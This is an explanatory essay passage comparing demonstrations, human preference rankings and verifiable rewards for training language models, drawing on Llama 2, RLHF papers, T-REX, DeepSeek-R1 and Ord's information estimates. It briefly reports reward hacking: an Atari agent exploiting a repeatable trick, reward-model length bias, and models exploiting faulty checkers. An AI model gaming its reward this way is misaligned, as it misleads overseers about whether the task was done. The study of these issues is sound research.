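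Distillation also requires a better model that already exists, so a company with the most capable model in a field has no stronger teacher to copy. It can pay more skilled people to write demonstrations or select its model's best attempts, but to improve further it needs feedback from someone or something that can recognize a better response without having to produce one.

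## The case for human rankings

Advocates of rankings argue that people can recognize better work than they can produce. A resident of the bridge town who could not write for a newspaper can still read two summaries of the article and tell which explains the closure more clearly. If this is generally true, rankings can keep improving a model after it has caught up with the people who write its demonstrations, at least until its responses differ in ways that raters cannot see.

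*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, makes this argument from experience. Many of its developers had expected to rely on demonstrations, which give the model more information per example. They stopped collecting them at 27,540, after examining 180 examples and finding that the model's responses were often as good as the handwritten ones. They put more of their annotation effort into comparisons and collected over 1.4 million.

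"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" says that after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), "the model's performance is capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators." Annotators also vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them all learns from their worst responses as well as their best. Someone comparing two responses only has to notice which is worse, so a reward model soon learns to give poor responses low scores. Annotators can also judge responses that none of them would have thought to write, much as people who cannot paint can criticize a painting.

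The passage describes two benefits of rankings. The first is removing occasional bad responses, which sampling at a low temperature also does, as it did for the chess models. The second is teaching a model whether a response that no demonstrator would have written is good, which demonstrations cannot do. Meta's developers offered this second benefit as a hypothesis about why language models had begun to outperform human annotators on some writing tasks, but did not test it against a larger set of demonstrations.

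### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

Researchers used human comparisons to train agents in simulators before they trained chatbots this way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but cannot necessarily demonstrate. One was a backflip by a simulated hopping robot. A reward function for a backflip is hard to write, and a person would struggle to demonstrate one because the robot's body is so unlike a human's.

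A person watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. From these choices, a reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment, with higher totals for clips the person was more likely to prefer. Reinforcement learning trained the robot to increase the predicted reward, and its new attempts supplied more clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is a video because there was no score to measure.

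"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested the method on tasks with a known reward that was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained by the same algorithm on the real score. Agents rarely pass another car by chance, so the real score gave little guidance early on, while raters rewarded any progress toward passing one.

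People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. The experiments show that comparisons alone can define a task, but without an imitation baseline they cannot show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations for tasks that people can do.

### Summaries that readers preferred to the originals

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made that comparison for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They first trained models to imitate short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from several sources, including the models and the original posters. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it for reinforcement learning.

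In the final test, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons over the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. The team sampled from every model at a temperature of zero, so the larger model fell short of the posters even with whatever benefit comes from suppressing occasional mistakes.

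The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. Even with length adjusted for, labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. On a seven-point scale, they gave full marks to 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained by imitation. It also summarized news articles almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, although it had learned only from Reddit.

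This is good evidence that rankings can make a model better than its demonstrators, but these demonstrators were forum users summarizing their own posts, not skilled writers. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how far those would have narrowed the gap.

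InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Its wins over the much larger GPT-3 reflect both demonstrations and rankings, because GPT-3 had received neither. The comparison with a baseline trained only on the demonstrations is more relevant to rankings, and labelers preferred InstructGPT in about 73% of those cases. Ouyang and colleagues also found that labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, so the rankings had taught the model more than the tastes of one group of contractors. But the amounts of data were again unequal, since the rankings covered more than twice as many prompts as the demonstrations.

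### How a score can point beyond the best example

Suppose that a resident needs four facts from the bridge article: when the bridge closes, why, which detour to take and when it will reopen. Three summaries contain none, one and two of these facts. Raters prefer a summary with one more fact 73% of the time, and prefer the two-fact summary to the one with no facts 88% of the time. Let the reward model's score be $r = wn$, where $n$ is the number of facts and $w$ is a weight it has to learn. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

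$$\sigma(w) = 0.73, \qquad \sigma(2w) = 0.88$$

and $w = 1$ satisfies both.

| Facts in the summary | Did raters see one? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | No | 3 |
| 4 | No | 4 |

The reward model gives a four-fact summary the highest score, even though nobody has written or ranked one. It predicts that raters would prefer this summary to the best existing one 88% of the time, and reinforcement learning would push the language model toward writing it. A model that imitated all three existing summaries would average one fact, and a model that imitated only the best would include two.

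The prediction is reliable only if the score depends on the right feature. If the three summaries were also 20, 30 and 40 words long, a score of 0.1 points per word would fit the same rankings perfectly, but it would be highest for the longest summary possible. Only rankings that separate the two features, such as a comparison between a short summary with many facts and a long one with few, could correct this. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a similar bias toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

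In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested whether such extrapolation works in practice. Their method, T-REX, learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For most of the eight Atari games in the study, they recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at successive early stages of its training and ranked them by final score. They hid the on-screen score and trained a reward model to tell which of two short excerpts came from the better playthrough. A new agent then learned to play using only that reward.

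The new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table lists five of them, along with the scores of an imitation method trained on the same recordings.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The imitation method scored below the average demonstration in every game, so the best demonstration is the fairer standard. In Breakout and Enduro, the learned reward rose with the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations, as in the bridge example. The reward extrapolated badly in Hero and Q\*bert. The agent scored nothing in Hero, but it won in Q\*bert by finding a trick it could repeat for points, so its very high score there is not evidence that the learned reward was accurate.

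The conditions were favorable because the rankings came from the true scores and the recordings followed one agent as it improved. Brown and colleagues also tried rankings from crowd workers, who watched pairs of recordings and chose the better player. Even after they took the most common of six answers for each pair and dropped the ties, only 63% to 88% of the labels were correct, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best of them in three of five games.

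### Why it can help to learn a judge first

T-REX and RLHF both train a reward model on rankings, then train a second model to score well under it. It isn't obvious why this should work better than training on the rankings directly. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the rankings do. The responses generated during reinforcement learning add none, because the reward model scores them rather than a person.

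Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF produces the same model as fitting the rankings directly, the way DPO does, if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of scoring functions and training finds the exact optimum at each step. This is true for any number of rankings.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained open models called Pythia to summarize Reddit posts, using human comparisons and the DPO loss in both arms. In one arm, they trained the model directly on the comparisons. In the other, they first trained a reward model on those comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model scored them, and they used DPO to train the language model on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries. Both arms started from the same SFT model and took the same number of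 training steps.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the arm with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the direct arm. The difference stayed about the same when the team trained on smaller portions of the data. The direct arm was a strong baseline, with higher scores than earlier work had reported for DPO, including that of Rafailov and colleagues.

The researchers considered several explanations and favor the view that learning to judge summaries is simpler than learning to write them. Another possibility was that fresh samples might make the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model wrote summaries barely changed the result.

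They illustrate the idea with a maze. A judge of routes only has to check whether a route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know which way to turn in every cell. A maze of 100 cells with four directions in each has $4^{100}$ possible sets of directions. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the natural logarithm of $4^{100}$ is about 139. If there were only 1,000 plausible judges, the logarithm would be about 7, so learning to judge would take roughly a twentieth as many examples.

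Real reward models complicate this argument because they usually have the same architecture as the language model and could in principle represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore add an assumption, for which they cite earlier research, that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. Training a reward model then tends to find a simple judge, and reinforcement learning finds the language model that does best under it. The two procedures end up searching different sets:

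$$\hat\pi_{\text{direct}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \ell(\pi), \qquad \hat\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{simple}}}\, \ell(\pi)$$

Here $\ell(\pi)$ measures how well the scores implied by a language model $\pi$ explain the human rankings, $\Pi$ is the set of all language models the network can represent, and $\Pi_{\text{simple}}$ contains only the models in $\Pi$ that are optimal for some simple judge. The smaller set is easier to search with limited data. The equation for RLHF is exact only under idealized conditions, one of which is that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum.

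Another result supports the idea that judging summaries is relatively simple. When used to pick the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the language model did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

### When the advantage disappears

If this explanation is correct, training a reward model first should not help on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues constructed two such tasks. In one, the model had to summarize each post in two words. For summaries this short, knowing which ones are good is little different from knowing what to write, and the reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

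The other task kept the normal length but ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. A reward model would need the reference for every post to judge summaries this way, and a model that had the reference could copy it. The reward model brought no improvement on this task, although a further round of direct training raised the score slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

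If the explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish with unlimited rankings, because they would eventually determine the right response everywhere. The experiments could not confirm this, since the advantage did not shrink as the data increased. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the alternatives.

Both arms of these experiments used the same rankings, so the results support learning a judge first more directly than they support rankings over demonstrations. They also concern a different sense in which judging is easier than doing. Meta's developers meant that people can assess responses they could not have written, while Swamy and colleagues mean that neural networks may need fewer examples to learn to judge than to write. The networks' advantage saves data and should fade as data accumulates. But if people can judge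 responses better than any they could write, no quantity of their demonstrations would make up for the missing rankings, and a model trained with rankings would have a higher cap. That depends on how reliable raters remain as responses improve, which critics dispute.

### What developers still use rankings for

Rankings were the main source of improvement after SFT for *Llama 2*. Meta collected them in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Each round needed new comparisons of the latest model's responses, because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on responses unlike those it was trained on. The reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices on 81% of pairs where they called one response significantly better, but on only 55% where they saw almost no difference. As a model's responses become more uniformly good, more of the pairs are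 likely to be this close.

Technical reports from 2026 describe a smaller role for rankings. Rufus-Air uses RLHF only in a final stage, which improved its creative writing, a task with no answer key, and Mellum2 does not use RLHF at all.

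## The case for automatic checks

Advocates of automatic checks argue that a checker isn't limited by what people can write, as demonstrations are, or by what raters can notice, as rankings are. It accepts a correct result even if nobody could have produced it or can explain how the model reached it, and it applies the same test to the millionth attempt as to the first.

Factoring shows how this is possible. 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes takes 23 tries, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly with larger numbers. If two primes have 1,000 digits each, recovering them from their product is practically impossible, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second. A program that rewarded correct factors would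 still give accurate feedback to a model that factored better than any mathematician.

Few training tasks are as favorable. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that need a stored answer, such as competition mathematics problems. Somebody has already solved any problem with a stored answer, so the model can still earn reward for a method that nobody would have demonstrated, but not for an answer that nobody knows. For these tasks, the argument holds only if skills learned on solved problems also carry over to unsolved ones.

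### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, based a general prediction on the difference between solving and checking. His "verifier's law" holds that training AI to do a task is easy in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

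1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the solution's true quality.
5. The check can rank many solutions to the same problem by quality.

Wei's reason is that a model learns fastest when it can make many updates, each based on an informative signal. Most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, a continuous score, because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei notes that averaging the results over many problems produces one. A graded score on each problem would also help GRPO, which could then favor the closest attempt even when every attempt in a group fails.

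Checking an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet proposed in a moment takes years to test.

As evidence for the law, Wei observes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of those proposed so far. But researchers choose benchmarks partly because they are easy to score. To show that checkability caused the success, Wei would need a comparable set of hard-to-check tasks on which AI made less progress. The law is also hard to refute, because a defender could say that any unsolved task was impossible to solve. The five conditions are more useful as a guide to which tasks suit RLVR than as a law.

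Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking. It was used to look for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. This problem meets all five conditions and needs no answer key, because a program can confirm that the shapes fit and measure the outer hexagon. Wei compares the search to overfitting on a single problem, which is acceptable when the problem is unsolved and valuable. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence that a checker can pick out better results than people have found, but not that training against a checker gives a model skills it can use on other problems.

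### Reward from the world

David Silver, known for his work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, extend the argument beyond tasks with exact answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they claim that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made.

They do not think rankings solve this problem. A rater usually judges an action before seeing its consequences, which they call prejudgement, so a model cannot discover strategies the rater undervalues. They think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They instead propose grounded rewards, which are signals the environment produces in response to the model's actions.

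A person's opinion can be a grounded reward if the person is reporting a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty is reporting a result, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. For the bridge article, an editor's ranking of two summaries would be a prejudgement, but a count of how many readers of each summary took the right detour would be grounded.

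The best evidence for automatic checks comes from fields with exact rules. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks formal proofs. It became the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

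Outside such fields, the proposal is still a plan. Silver and Sutton suggest resting heart rate as part of the reward for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate. A user's feedback would adjust how much each signal counts. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered simulations with one precise reward but did not progress to open-ended problems. Many of the proposed signals would also fail Wei's conditions. Exam results, for example, arrive months after a lesson and depend on much besides the tutor, so they would give few, noisy updates.

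### Tülu 3 gives the method a name

For language models, developers began with much simpler checks. Researchers trained models on checked answers in mathematics, or on feedback from running code. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) later coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and made the method one stage in training a general assistant.

The training set contained 29,946 prompts. Half were mathematics problems from GSM8K and a harder set called MATH, and a program compared each final answer with the answer key. The other half were instructions containing a constraint that a program can test, such as a minimum number of words. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. The table gives scores before and after this stage for three sizes of model. IFEval tests whether a model follows constraints like those in the instructions.

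| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70 billion | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| 405 billion | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

Most of the gains from training with automatic checks are small. The largest was on MATH at 405 billion parameters, but part of it recovered what preference tuning had lost when it lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9. The average across all benchmarks rose by 0.4 points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the middle one.

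Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the checker's reward, but the checker alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the combination made average scores noisier. An exact reward did not prevent overoptimization, however. Models that drifted further from their starting point usually scored lower on average across the benchmarks, because the checker measured only the targeted skills.

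### R1-Zero learns without demonstrations

DeepSeek-AI used far more reinforcement learning in work it released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in *Nature*, after peer review, that September. For R1-Zero, the company skipped SFT because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that people's written solutions often leave out the steps where the solver checks or reconsiders the work.

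R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward came from comparing the final answer with a reference answer, or from running code against tests. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between designated tags before answering, but neither part depended on how the model reasoned.

The developers chose not to use learned reward models for these tasks, whether to score final answers or individual steps, because they had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking during long reinforcement learning runs. Retraining a reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

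Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. By the end, it scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised its score to 86.7%.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not favor length. This is probably because attempts that included checking and second tries more often ended in the right answer, so reinforcement learning made them more likely. At one point in training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. Partway through one equation, it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and began rechecking its steps. Part of the growth came from a change of settings, since both length and accuracy jumped when the developers doubled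 the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200.

R1-Zero shows that a model can learn to write long, self-correcting solutions without anyone writing examples of them for post-training, though it may have seen similar reasoning in pretraining. DeepSeek-AI reports that the base model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The company concludes that base models already have much of the potential for such reasoning. Whether rewards from automatic checks add anything beyond that potential is a separate dispute. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside DeepSeek's models, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

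### Why R1 went back to demonstrations

DeepSeek-AI began R1's training with a few thousand demonstrations to make its reasoning more readable than R1-Zero's, and says it did this mainly to improve user experience. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives stability as another reason, since reinforcement learning from scratch can lead to repetitive loops.

To make these demonstrations, the developers sampled several solutions to each problem from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and had the right final answer. Annotators rewrote some of them in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

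The company tested the model after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition, IF-Eval tests instruction following, and AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses.

| Most recent training | AIME | CNMO | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: checks only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1: a few thousand demonstrations | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
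| R1: checks | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1: about 800,000 demonstrations | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1: checks and preference rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training on a few thousand demonstrations raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. This is a strong result for imitation, but the solutions came from a model that had learned to produce them through automatic checks, so the demonstrations transferred a skill that already existed.

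Making R1 more readable may have lowered its performance. Its CNMO score never returned to R1-Zero's 88.1%, and in a separate experiment the developers found that rewarding the model for staying in one language slightly lowered its performance. The two models differed in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the changes made for readability. Checks contributed little to R1's AlpacaEval score, shown in the last column. The stage that relied on them added 5.7 points, while the final stage, which included preference rewards, added 25.5.

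### How far the method has spread

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says R1's training process has become the de facto reference for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Rufus-Air and Mellum2, whose 2026 reports were discussed earlier, were both trained partly with RLVR. These sources don't show what share of new models is trained with it, and Lambert and colleagues noted in 2024 that most developers of successful models disclose little about their post-training.

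A checker does not guarantee a result like R1-Zero's. Verma reports that DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, beat R1-Zero on the AIME with half the training steps, but that the plain GRPO baseline in the same study scored far lower and collapsed.

### Paying once for a checker

Wei points out that people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to grade a competition problem, and thorough tests let people find out whether a program works without reading it line by line.

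This changes how costs grow. Let $F$ be the one-time cost of preparing a check for a problem, $c$ the computing cost of generating and checking one attempt, and $n$ the number of attempts. The average cost of a graded attempt is then

$$\frac{F}{n} + c$$

Suppose an expert charges \$20 to write and confirm an answer, and each attempt costs 5 cents in computing. A thousand attempts checked automatically against that answer would cost \$70, or 7 cents each. If a person graded every attempt for \$1, the same thousand would cost \$1,050. At these invented prices, the stored answer is cheaper after 20 attempts. In one set of experiments, Lambert and colleagues made about 100,000 attempts at GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, so they used each stored answer about 13 times.

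Preparing an automatic check can take a lot of work. DeepSeek-AI collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that do not publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests. The developers used known correct solutions to discard invalid tests, then chose tests that exposed faults in known wrong ones. They could do this because contestants had already written both kinds of solution. In a field without past exams or contests, a developer would have to pay people to write them.

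Each attempt also still has a computing cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of training R1 at \$294,000, on top of about \$6 million DeepSeek had already spent. Even if the entire \$294,000 had gone to R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, each would have cost less than 6 cents.

Developers buy rankings one at a time, but a reward model trained on them can grade any number of attempts. Meta still had to keep buying comparisons for *Llama 2* because its reward model lost accuracy as the chat model changed, whereas the answer to the pencil problem is still 6 however much the model improves. Rankings don't always require human labor. DeepSeek-AI trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its language models, which saves money but makes the reward depend on that model's judgment.

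### Which work has a checker

The table applies Wei's conditions to twelve kinds of work. He discusses only some of these kinds, so most entries are rough judgments. They assume that no language model acts as the judge.

| Work | Agreed standard | Fast | Many at once | Low noise | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Competition mathematics with an answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
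| Proof in a formal language | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Packing shapes into the smallest hexagon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short program with thorough tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Finding an obscure fact online | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Fixing a bug in a large codebase | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Tutoring for a language exam | Mostly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
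| Factual essay | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Summary of the bridge article | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Diet for the general population | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Business strategy | No | No | No | No | No |

RLVR has had most of its success on tasks like those in the first five rows. For bug fixing, the main obstacle is how long evaluations take. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for this reason, and R1 improved only modestly on the company's earlier model in that area. The developers expected to reduce the problem by running evaluations in parallel with training.

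Faster computers would not help with business strategy. A company can follow only one strategy at a time, its profits depend on competitors and the wider economy, and its owners may disagree about whether to prioritize this year's profit or the next decade's growth.

Even advocates accept that automatic checks work only where there is a reliable checker. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because their correctness was hard to determine, and for tasks such as writing it relied on human-annotated demonstrations and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It predicts that machines will surpass people at any task a checker can evaluate effectively, however complex for humans. Wei likewise expects AI to be much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. On this view, the need for a checker limits which tasks a model can practice, and developers hope to widen that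 range with rubrics and formal proofs. The advocates' case also assumes that the checker is right, since a model trained against a faulty one can learn to exploit its mistakes.

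## How much one demonstration, one ranking or one check can teach

A checker can grade millions of attempts, but each grade contains very little information. A demonstration of the pencil problem gives the model every step of a solution, while a check only marks the model's solution right or wrong. Critics conclude that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient way to train a model. Its defenders answer that a check tests exactly what the developer wants, whereas much of the wording in a demonstration doesn't matter.

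The information in a demonstration, a ranking or a check can be measured in bits. If the model assigns probability $q$ to an outcome, seeing that outcome provides $-\log_2 q$ bits. A fair coin toss provides 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand outcome provides about 10. The SFT loss measures the same quantity using the natural logarithm instead of base 2, so a loss of about 0.69 equals 1 bit.

### Ord's estimate

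Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than next-token prediction. He compares the two by the bits available for each token the model processes.

For next-token prediction, Ord starts from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Identifying one takes about 16 bits, so an untrained network could learn at most that much from each token. Once the model knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates that it is about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

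A checker gives at most 1 bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard reasoning problem, which works out to less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that an AI agent writes about a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour or more, which works out to less than 0.000001 bits per token. The ratio of 3 bits per token to these figures is 30,000 for the reasoning problem, within his headline range, and 3 million for the software task, above it.

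Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ weights and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. If each weight holds about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But networks may store far less. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, cites research that found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight. At that capacity, GPT-4 would have room for only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times what a check provides per token on a 10,000-token attempt.

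Ord stresses that his figures are maximums and that a model may learn much less from either source. He also accepts that a bit about whether the model completed its task can be worth more than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He guesses that because reinforcement learning provides so little information, it would make a model very good at the tasks it practices but bring fewer unexpected improvements elsewhere than pretraining did.

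Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, looks for related evidence in OpenAI's published charts. Raising a model's AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more compute when the model is answering, or by his estimate about 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. He says this fits the information argument, but it supports it only weakly. If checks gave 10,000 times less information throughout training, every gain would take 10,000 times more compute, but a further gain would still require the same multiple of the compute already used. That multiple would be larger only if checks became less efficient as training went on, which could happen because attempts get longer, as R1-Zero's did.

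### A label, a check and a ranking

A check provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Suppose a task has a one-token answer, and the model gives the right answer with probability $p$. A label, which is a demonstration of the right answer, provides $-\log_2 p$ bits. A check on the model's own answer provides, on average, at most the binary entropy of $p$:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

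| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from a check | Checks needed to match a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 | 92,000 |

The check seems to provide more information than the label in the top row because the two columns measure slightly different things. The label's figure assumes the answer the model expected was right, while the check's figure is an average that includes the more surprising cases where the model was wrong. If both were averages, a label would always provide at least as much information as a check, because anyone who has the right answer can also do the check.

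The lower rows show that checks provide little information when the model rarely succeeds. At a pass rate of 1%, most checks only confirm a failure that was already very likely. With GRPO's groups of 8 attempts, about 92% of groups would contain no success and produce no update. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about as much compute as the last, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends most of its training at pass rates where checks provide almost no information.

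*LoRA Without Regret* puts the typical loss on training text at around 1 bit per token, so a 100-token demonstration of how to solve the pencil problem would contain about 100 bits. Many of those bits concern phrasing, such as whether the solution begins with "First" or "The teacher bought".

A ranking of two responses provides at most 1 bit, and less when the result is predictable because one response is clearly better. A full ordering of $K$ responses has $K!$ possible results, so it provides at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits. That is 4.6 bits for four responses and 18.5 for nine, the smallest and largest sets that InstructGPT's labelers ordered. Counting pairs overstates the information because some results follow from others. Four responses form six pairs, but if a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the result for A and C adds nothing. Raters' mistakes reduce the information further.

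### What a whole training run can contain

John Schulman, who wrote *LoRA Without Regret*, gives a formal argument for the limit of about 1 bit per attempt. In the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, the update from one attempt is a product $G = S \times A$. $S$ is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, and $A$ is the advantage. $S$ depends only on what the model wrote, so the reward affects the update only through $A$. Given everything that happened earlier in training, this means that

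$$I(G; R) \le H(A) \le \log_2 B$$

where $I(G;R)$ is the information the update contains about the reward function $R$, $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. With two values, the limit is 1 bit, whatever the size of the model. Schulman notes that other forms of reinforcement learning might extract more, for example by training the model to predict what happens after its actions.

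These limits allow a rough comparison of datasets from earlier sections, assuming 1 bit per token for demonstrations.

| Feedback | Amount | Approximate maximum |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's demonstrations | 750,000 tokens | 0.75 million bits |
| InstructGPT's rankings | 33,000 orderings of 4 to 9 responses | 0.15 to 0.6 million bits |
| Llama 2's rankings | 1.4 million pairs | 1.4 million bits |
| R1-Zero's checks | 5.3 million attempts | 5.3 million bits |

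R1-Zero made so many attempts that it had the largest total, even though each attempt provided very little. The poor ratio in Ord's argument concerns compute, and a stored answer can take little human labor even when it takes a lot of compute.

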